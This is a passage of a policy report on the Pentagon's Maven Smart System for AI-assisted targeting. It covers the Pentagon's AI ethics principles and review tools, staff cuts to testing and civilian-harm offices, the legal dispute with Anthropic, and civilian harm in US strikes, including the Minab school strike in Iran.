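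The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June 2026, and its public record lists no later step. As of early December, its AI provisions therefore still appear to be a proposal. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December by negotiating a new text under a different number, so the final law could combine the Senate's detailed requirements with the House's wider scope, or leave out both.

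## The Pentagon's AI ethical principles and the tools for applying them to targeting software

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply to MSS, although Congress has yet to decide how far the rules for autonomous weapons should cover it. The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 for all its AI, whether or not the software is part of a weapon. They are short and general, so officials later produced worksheets, tests and training courses to help people apply them. Since 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the staff who do some of this work and told the department to adopt AI faster.

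### Five principles as questions about MSS

Military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The middle column of the table condenses the official wording, taken from CDAO's *A Closer Look* and a copy of it on a British academic website, AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

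| Principle | What it requires | A question to ask of MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI. | Who approved this target, and did they have time to look at the image? |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. | Does the model mistake civilian lorries for launchers more often in some countries than in others? |
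| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data. | Can a reviewer see which sensor and which model version produced the detection? |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life. | Has anyone tested this model on this terrain and in this season? |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. | How would a unit notice that the model was failing, and could it carry on without it? |

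None of the principles sets a minimum accuracy or review time, and some leave important terms undefined. Traceability, for example, requires "relevant personnel" to understand the technology but doesn't specify who they are. If the term covers engineers but not approving officers, the Pentagon could satisfy the principle even when the officer doesn't know where a detection came from. In Stanley's demonstration of MSS, the target's name showed that a model had found the vehicle, but not which model or which sensor.

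Reliability is probably the hardest principle for MSS to satisfy. Finding tanks in satellite images of open ground is a well-defined use that a team can test. But MSS now supports tasks ranging from targeting to budgeting, and a good result in one use is weak evidence that the system will be reliable in another.

The "equitable" principle is relevant to targeting software as well as to decisions such as hiring, because a detection model's errors can fall mainly on one group. For example, a model trained on data from places where only armies drive heavy lorries may repeatedly mark farmers' lorries elsewhere as military.

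### The Responsible AI Toolkit

In 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a strategy and implementation pathway with 64 lines of effort for putting the principles into practice, according to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*. The pathway's main product was the RAI Toolkit, which CDAO announced in November 2023 (*Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023).

The toolkit is a long online questionnaire for teams that build or buy AI. It indicates who should answer each question, links to more than 70 software tools and lets the team export its answers as a file. Its core is an assessment called SHIELD, with six activities:

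1. **Set foundations:** find the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply.
2. **Hone operationalizations:** turn them into requirements that someone can measure.
3. **Improve and innovate:** change the design to reduce the risks.
4. **Evaluate status:** test whether the system meets the requirements.
5. **Log for traceability:** record what the team did and why.
6. **Detect:** monitor the system after release.

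The official names are vague, so these descriptions are partly interpretation. During the assessment, the team keeps a list of "statements of concern", short descriptions of what could go wrong. A companion document helps the team estimate the risks, though CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* describes itself as voluntary.

CDAO described the 2023 toolkit as a "minimum viable product" that began with the technology. It planned to add guidance on operations later. The toolkit was therefore more useful to people building a detection model than to a commander deciding how many detections an analyst should review in an hour.

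### Assessing a model that detects rocket launchers

The questions in this example come from CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, but the model and the answers are invented. Suppose a company is building a model to find truck-mounted rocket launchers in satellite images.

The team first describes the intended use, including "a complete set of situations and conditions expected". It might write that the model will flag possible launchers for an analyst in daylight images of farmland taken in summer and winter. The team then translates this description into functions, such as drawing a box around each launcher, and technical goals, such as finding 90 percent of launchers and locating each within ten metres.

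The team then estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. CDAO also asks what could happen if someone used the system for a purpose its developers didn't intend. For example, a unit might connect this model to software that nominates targets automatically, and false detections that had only wasted analysts' time could then become targets.

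The team writes down its main worries as statements of concern. One might be that the model misses launchers in snow and mistakes grain lorries for launchers. The team also estimates each concern's likelihood and impact, and proposes a remedy.

CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* asks for benchmarks of success and failure. Suppose the test images contain 360 launchers on bare ground and 40 in snow, and the model finds 348 of those on bare ground and 16 of those in snow. It finds 91 percent overall, which beats the target, but misses 60 percent of the launchers in snow. One of the toolkit's questions is whether error rates are consistent in unusual cases, so a team that answers honestly can't rely on the overall score alone.

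The team could retrain the model on winter images, tell units to switch it off in snow, or require a second sensor before anyone nominates a winter detection as a target. CDAO also asks how the team will measure whether such remedies reduce the mental load on users. This matters because analysts may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every box.

The toolkit is weaker on the human's role. Its questions cover what degree of human involvement is needed, whether there is a procedure for human approval, and whether the division of responsibility is clear. The team could truthfully answer that an analyst must click "accept" before a detection goes forward, even if the analyst has only three seconds and a blurred image, because the questions don't cover review time.

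Before release, the team completes a model card, a short document that typically describes the training data, the tested conditions and the known weaknesses. CDAO also asks for a schedule for collecting new data and retraining the model. If analysts reject 20 percent of detections in September and 50 percent in December, the model is probably failing in winter. But if analysts accept nearly every detection, the rejection rate will stay low even while errors rise, so the team also needs someone to recheck a random sample.

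The assessment could reveal serious faults before anyone used the model. But it leaves the team to set its own benchmarks, and the people who answer the questions may also be under pressure to deliver the model on time.

### NGA's accreditation and training

NGA, which runs the development of Maven's detection models, checks models through a separate process. In August 2024 Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. He said that positive identification determines whether the United States is correct or has to make "some sort of an apology", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

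NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. This is more like auditing a laboratory than repeating its experiments. A good audit might reveal that the test images were too similar to the training images. But accreditation alone doesn't show how often a model is right, and a properly tested model with modest accuracy could presumably pass.

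In 2026 NGA invited companies to submit computer-vision models by 21 July. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the process takes 90 days and that accredited models count as vetted for operational use. Accreditation may also help a company win contracts.

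The XVIII Airborne Corps's development cycle at Scarlet Dragon also lasts ninety days. If every new version had to go through the whole accreditation process, it would finish just as the next version arrived. NGA could avoid this by accrediting a company's methods and running a shorter test on each update. Its public descriptions don't cover how it treats retrained models, although retraining is the usual fix when a Maven model fails in new terrain.

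NGA has also created a course in responsible AI, with separate material for people who develop its kind of AI and people who use it. It held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge. According to NGA, the course covers the law of armed conflict and ways to limit collateral damage. This is compatible with Probasco's statement that MSS had no formal training, because a course on interpreting AI detections doesn't teach an officer how to run a target board. NGA has not said how many of the more than 100,000 MSS users have taken the course.

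### The public record on Maven

The requirements of these tools are much easier to find than evidence that anyone has used them on Maven. No completed toolkit assessment of MSS or a Maven model appears to be public, nor does a list of the Maven models NGA has accredited. The best evidence of testing still comes from Scarlet Dragon, and few of those results are public.

Outside reviews have mostly dealt with subjects other than how often the models are right. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of how Project Maven managed its contracts. In April 2025 GAO reviewed CJADC2, the plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders that MSS now supports. According to CSIS, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the effort and did not track progress toward specific goals. GAO also found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". If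 that applies to MSS, one unit might discover that a model fails in snow while another keeps relying on it there.

In a more general report on weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers in planning a purchase, testing repeatedly during development and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of them. Scarlet Dragon already did much of what GAO recommended, so it may have been better than many formal programmes at finding faults.

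Some of the missing records may be classified, with good reason, since an enemy who knew that a model failed in snow could move its launchers when it snowed. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold whether anyone completed an assessment, which office reviewed it and whether the reviewers were independent of the programme.

### Cuts to the testing office

Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with a system in realistic conditions. For MSS, it could measure the combined errors of people and software, which tests of the detection model alone can't do.

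The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, oversees such tests for major systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he also expected to save $300 million a year.

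The armed services also test their own systems, so a review could well find some duplication. But DOT&E is useful because it doesn't answer to the service that wants the system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but might remove critical independent oversight.

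A year later, GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026, and its summary page). The remaining staff each had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. GAO warned that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That article puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 82 civilians reported in 2025, so the two counts must include different staff.

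The office's oversight of fast-moving programmes is especially limited. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a shortcut for fielding new equipment quickly, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. These figures are not specific to MSS, but the office best placed to check its test results independently had about half its former staff when Feinberg promised rigorous testing for the system in March 2026.

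### Civilian-harm staff

Pentagon staff who work on civilian harm study past strikes and advise commanders on future ones. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan that placed these specialists in military commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress also wrote the centre into law. In early 2025, under Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the policy office responsible for the plan, according to press reports at the time. Hegseth has argued more generally that the military should focus on lethality and that restrictive rules of engagement hinder fighting.

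A targeting cell under pressure to deal with the next target has little time to investigate the last one. Specialists in a separate organisation who learn that a strike killed people in a warehouse can trace the error to a wrong label or an out-of-date no-strike list, and warn other units. There is still a reasonable case for leaving this work to commanders and their lawyers.

### The January 2026 strategy and what is still in force

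Hegseth set out a new approach to AI in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo treats testing as one of several possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also tells CDAO to arrange for the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, so that troops don't have to use models that are months or years old. One of its seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

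A newer model may make fewer errors, which is a good reason to replace old ones quickly. But 30 days is a third of the time NGA takes to accredit a computer-vision model. The deadline seems to be aimed mainly at language models, so it may not often conflict with NGA's accreditation process. Even so, a month leaves little time to find out how often a new language model introduces errors when it summarises intelligence.

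A section on "Responsible AI" changes what the Pentagon means by the term. It rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It does not mention the five principles. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The 2020 principles mostly cover the Pentagon's own obligations, while the new meaning is mostly about what suppliers may build into their products or forbid customers from doing with them.

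As of December 2026, the five principles still appear to be in force. The January strategy doesn't repeal them, no later repeal appears to have been published, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 repeats them. The official story about their adoption is now labelled as part of a "historical collection", but the label describes an old web page and doesn't withdraw the policy.

The tools' status is less certain. Hegseth ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which could mean rewriting the toolkit or ignoring it. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive a requirement to use the toolkit, because it is not a law. NGA was still accrediting models in the summer of 2026, and its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May that a "blueprint" for the agency's use of AI was nearly finished, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’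 coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a legal dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first language model in MSS. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon had previously accepted them. According to CSIS, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with "any lawful use" when they renegotiated a July 2025 contract. Anthropic refused.

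In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Both men accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

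The main disagreement is over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product when the law would allow more. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should set those limits, and that commanders can't rely on software whose maker might restrict it during an operation. Anthropic argues that a company can refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, and that a government customer that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. "Any lawful use" is also a broad standard in this area, because US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

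The military was using Claude in MSS during the Iran war. If, as officials say, a person approves every target in MSS, the restrictions would probably have made little difference to it. They would have mattered more if a unit had removed the last human approval. The Pentagon may also have objected to letting a company decide whether a particular arrangement violated the restrictions.

Courts have so far reached opposite results on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

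On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national-security tasks allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

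Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request appeared to be still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

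## What US strikes from 2017 to 2026 show about human review

The US military has used Maven in combat since 2017 but rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists, monitoring groups and leaks, and concerns a few strikes that killed civilians. Failures of human review are easier to discover than successes, because a strike on the wrong building leaves damage and witnesses, whereas the only record of an analyst rejecting a false detection, if any, is classified. These cases can show how human review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

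### Somalia after December 2017

In December 2017 Project Maven brought its detection models to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. The United States had carried out raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, most prominently against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven's models, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson writes that the risks of "messing up weren't as high" there. That was presumably true for the programme, but a mistaken strike was no less dangerous for Somali civilians.

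Nine years later the journalist Namir Shabibi used data from Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian casualties, to compare civilian harm in the two years before the models arrived with the two years after. The analysis appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) and on the Airwars site as *Maven's dawn*. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which follows from the first two.

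| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

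The change in risk per strike could also be due to chance. The rates correspond to about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four.

Harm per strike did not fall, although it should have if AI had made targeting much safer and nothing else had changed. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without AI.

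The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of more strikes and looser rules. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon won't disclose which strikes used it. The headline is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it as a claim about the cause.

The models' influence on these strikes is also uncertain. Analysts soon stopped using the first ones, whose boxes around detected objects flickered. If they seldom used the later versions either, Maven can't have caused or prevented much of the harm. The comparison is weak evidence against the early models and even weaker evidence about MSS in 2026.

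Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced civilian harm, is better supported. Asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply as reported contains no figures. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published the same day, describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. Supporting the company's claim would require comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules, which only the military could do.

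The military's count of civilian casualties would not have shown a change in either direction. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, in which American and allied attacks had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Some of those reports may have been false, but a command that recognises only two casualties in more than a decade has very few acknowledged mistakes to learn from.

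A US strike near the town of El Buur, Somalia, killed a woman and a child on 1 April 2018. The Intercept later published the Pentagon's investigation of the strike in a story that the Pulitzer Center (2023) also carries. The investigators found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after Maven reached Somalia, but no public account establishes whether AI had any part in it. With or without AI, staff can follow every required step and still kill a woman and a child, so their compliance does not show that the procedure led them to judge the target well.

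### Barisha, Syria, in October 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven's models detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

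About 300 metres from the raid, helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. Shabibi treats this as the vehicle that Maven detected. That is probably right, because the place, the night and the attack all match, but the military has not confirmed it.

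The detection of a vehicle was correct. A person then judged that the people inside were a threat, which made the vehicle a target. A vehicle near a raid could be carrying fighters or a bomb, and waiting to find out could have got the raiders killed. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American radio network NPR, but never released the results. It is therefore unclear what the commander saw, how long the decision took and whether there was any sign of hostility besides the vehicle's presence.

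Maven still affected the outcome, because the commander could not have ordered an attack on the vehicle if no one had noticed it. The model added a decision for the commander to make during a raid but provided no information about who was inside the vehicle.

Whether better detection protects civilians depends partly on what the people using it assume about whatever it finds. When Maven's models spotted the shepherd in the drone video, the planned target was already known and a stranger nearby was a reason to stop, so the detection could have saved lives. At Barisha, the commander apparently took the unknown vehicle as a possible enemy.

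### Iraq and Syria in February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Manson that computer vision had helped find targets for these strikes. This unusually open acknowledgement appeared in the same Bloomberg article as the estimate of 80 targets an hour. Moore also said that a person checked the result of each step involving AI. In the command's trials, software that recommended weapons and plans of attack had done worse than people.

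The strikes killed at least one civilian in Iraq, and the Iraqi government put the total at 16 dead, including civilians. Moore's acknowledgement covered the operation as a whole, so it doesn't establish that a model found the target where a civilian died. A civilian death also doesn't prove that anyone misidentified the target, because a bomb can hit the right weapons store and kill somebody next door. In that case, any mistake was in the estimate of harm.

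The operation is also poor evidence about rushed decisions. The attack in Jordan was on 28 January, so staff had five days to prepare, which works out to about 17 targets a day. Many were fixed sites that analysts had probably known about for longer, so if the review was inadequate, a shortage of time is not the obvious reason.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With help from MSS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, cites a Central Command fact sheet for the 13,000 figure but only a press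 report for the 1,000 figure.

Just Security reported 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 5,500 by 11 March. All these numbers are rounded, so rates calculated from them are approximate.

| Period | Targets struck | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 333 | 14 |
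| Days 5 to 12 | 3,500 | 438 | 18 |
| Days 13 to 38 | 7,500 | 288 | 12 |

Even the first day's rate of 42 targets an hour was far below the Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, although that aim also counts targets that people dismiss. Reviewing each of the 42 for ten minutes would keep seven people busy. If staff examined five candidates for every target struck, the work would take 35 people. Central Command could have found that many, so the totals alone don't prove that anyone rushed.

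The totals also don't show when people made the decisions. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If a staff had approved 1,000 targets over 50 eight-hour days, it would have made two and a half decisions an hour, and the aircraft and missiles could still have struck all 1,000 in a day. The rate of 42 targets an hour would then measure the size of the force and the quality of its planning.

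Quick decisions were more likely later, once aircraft had hit the prepared sites and crews were hunting launchers and boats that moved. Klare writes that MSS, combined with Claude, could go through damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. If the staff relied on such lists, they could have judged targets much more hastily in late March, at 12 an hour, than on the first day, at 42 an hour. This can't be checked without a public count of how many of the 13,000 targets were on a list before the war and how many the military found during it, and none exists.

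The White House's categories only partly show which targets staff could have checked in advance. It listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which together make up 38 percent of the total. Factories and most headquarters stay where they are, so advance checks were possible for them, but some air-defence systems are built to move.

Maven's contribution is just as hard to determine. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that a model found the target, that software proposed the weapon, or only that the target appeared on the map.

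Striking more targets also produces more errors, even if each review is as careful as before. By Hamre's account, NATO staff misidentified one target in about 900 during the Kosovo campaign, and that was probably an underestimate. The same rate in Iran would mean about 14 wrong targets in 38 days. A military that wants to strike ten times as many targets without making more mistakes has to cut the error rate of its reviews to a tenth of what it was.

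Some of the time that AI saved in Iran seems to have been clerical delay. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time for getting threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A pilot needs a warning about an enemy missile immediately, and a false alarm is unlikely to kill a civilian.

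### The claim of a tenfold increase

CSIS calls the first day's total "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". It doesn't give the baseline, but it would have to be about 100 targets a day. Judging by earlier wars, that seems too low.

David Deptula, one of the main planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, later counted about 150 separate targets attacked in its first 24 hours, besides troops and missile sites. The number of targets attacked on the first day in Iran was less than seven times that. On 21 March 2003, when the heavy bombing of Iraq began, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters to expect attacks on several hundred targets in the coming hours. If he meant 300 to 500, the Iran figure was two or three times as high.

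The comparison is even less favourable over a whole campaign. The coalition carried out about 20,000 strikes in 30 days in 2003, or 667 a day. Because a target may take more than one strike, this figure has to be converted into targets. By 11 March 2026 Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran, or about 1.8 strikes per target. At that ratio, the coalition would have attacked about 11,000 targets in 2003, or around 380 a day, slightly more than the American average in Iran.

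This calculation is rough, partly because commands count targets differently. One may record an airfield as a single target while another counts each hangar. Soldiers on the ground also found many of the targets in 2003. A different baseline would favour CSIS's claim, since NATO attacked only about 12 targets a day in Kosovo, where it had fewer aircraft and its members had to agree on targets. But the count of targets struck can't support a claim about what the software made possible, because the estimated increase ranges from none to almost thirtyfold depending on the baseline.

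A tenfold gain in the speed of staff work, like the one the anonymous NGA official credited to computer vision, is more plausible. Preparing a list of 1,000 targets with far fewer people would be an achievement, but it would not show up in the number of strikes, which also depends on the available aircraft and missiles and on the enemy's defenses.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once been part of the base. In the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, Reuters analysed satellite images, photographs and video and identified at least seven explosions along a line of about 325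 metres and at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). On 9 March, Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence for this. Israel doesn't have the missile, and two sources told CBS News that Israeli forces were not operating in the area (*Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*).

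A preliminary military inquiry found by 11 March that the United States was responsible (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)). A formal investigation followed. An official told NPR it would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public (2026)). Airwars (2026) records that as of June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

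The reported number of deaths has varied. Among the later accounts is O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | 11 March | At least 175 |
| Michigan Public | 12 March | At least 165 |
| Klare | May | More than 170 |
| Torpey | 20 September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157, with at least 95 wounded |
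| O'Connor | 26 November | 156, including 120 children |

The later figures are lower and close together, probably because investigators had time to match names and remove duplicates. Airwars also counts people hit at a pharmacy next to the school. On any of these counts, the strike is among the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades. O'Connor compares it with a 1988 case in which the overwhelmed crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, working with essentially no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

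### Old intelligence and ignored warnings

Klare reports that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps failed to show that the building had long ago become a school. A possible explanation, according to the New York Times (2026), is that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles, while Trump made the navy a main target of the war. Analysts may therefore have had an old file on the site when it suddenly became urgent.

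The school had maintained a website for years. An analyst who searched for the building's location or looked at recent pictures might have found the school in a few minutes, and so might a language model with access to public sources. A detection model would have been much less useful, because a military building's roof can look the same from above after the building becomes a school.

Three sources told CNN that officers had repeatedly ignored alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's report, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform". That could be MSS or a separate system that feeds it. Palantir's own target-management software can warn users that intelligence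 is getting old, so MSS would fit the description.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's AI system. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. But in March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime".

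These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officers could have relied on the software too much by trusting an entry because it was in the system, and too little by dismissing the system's alert that the entry was old. That would be a human error, but the software would still have contributed by presenting an unchecked entry in the same form as a checked one.

Maven's exact role is still uncertain. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he concludes that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Newswav reports that it was unknown whether the school was among the locations added shortly before the war. It could instead have been on a list for years as part of the base. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify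 points of interest. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Palantir could be right in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed, if it displayed the entry it had received and raised an alert. But the design could still be at fault, for example if officers could dismiss an alert about an old target with one click, or if the same alert appeared on hundreds of entries. Neither the company's statement nor the leaks establish how the alerts worked.

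### Whether speed made the error lethal

The writer Kevin Baker has attributed Minab to people who failed to update a database and others who had built a targeting system fast enough to make that failure lethal. He argues that blaming a chatbot misses the point. His argument is attractive because it explains how the software could work properly and still make a catastrophe more likely.

The first half is well supported, but the second, though plausible, is harder to prove because slow systems have produced the same kind of mistake. The databases also did not show the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its true location, and reviewers missed the error for weeks. Spreading the first day of US strikes over ten days would have spared the school only if someone had used the extra time to check its entry.

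The best evidence for Baker's view is the word "expediency", which suggests that the staff knew about a check and skipped it because they were in a hurry. At half an hour per target, re-verifying 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour day for 63 people. The half hour is an assumption, and complex sites would need longer, but if it is roughly right, the military could have done the check without delaying the war for long. The cuts to civilian-harm staff removed some of the people best suited to do it.

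Minab also weakens the reassuring explanation for the first day's pace, which is that staff chose most of the targets long before the war. That may be true, but a decision made years ago about a building that has since become a school is no safer than one made in a minute. For prepared targets, the date of the last human check matters most, and every target card could easily display it.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that if AI only copies how the military already works, it can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

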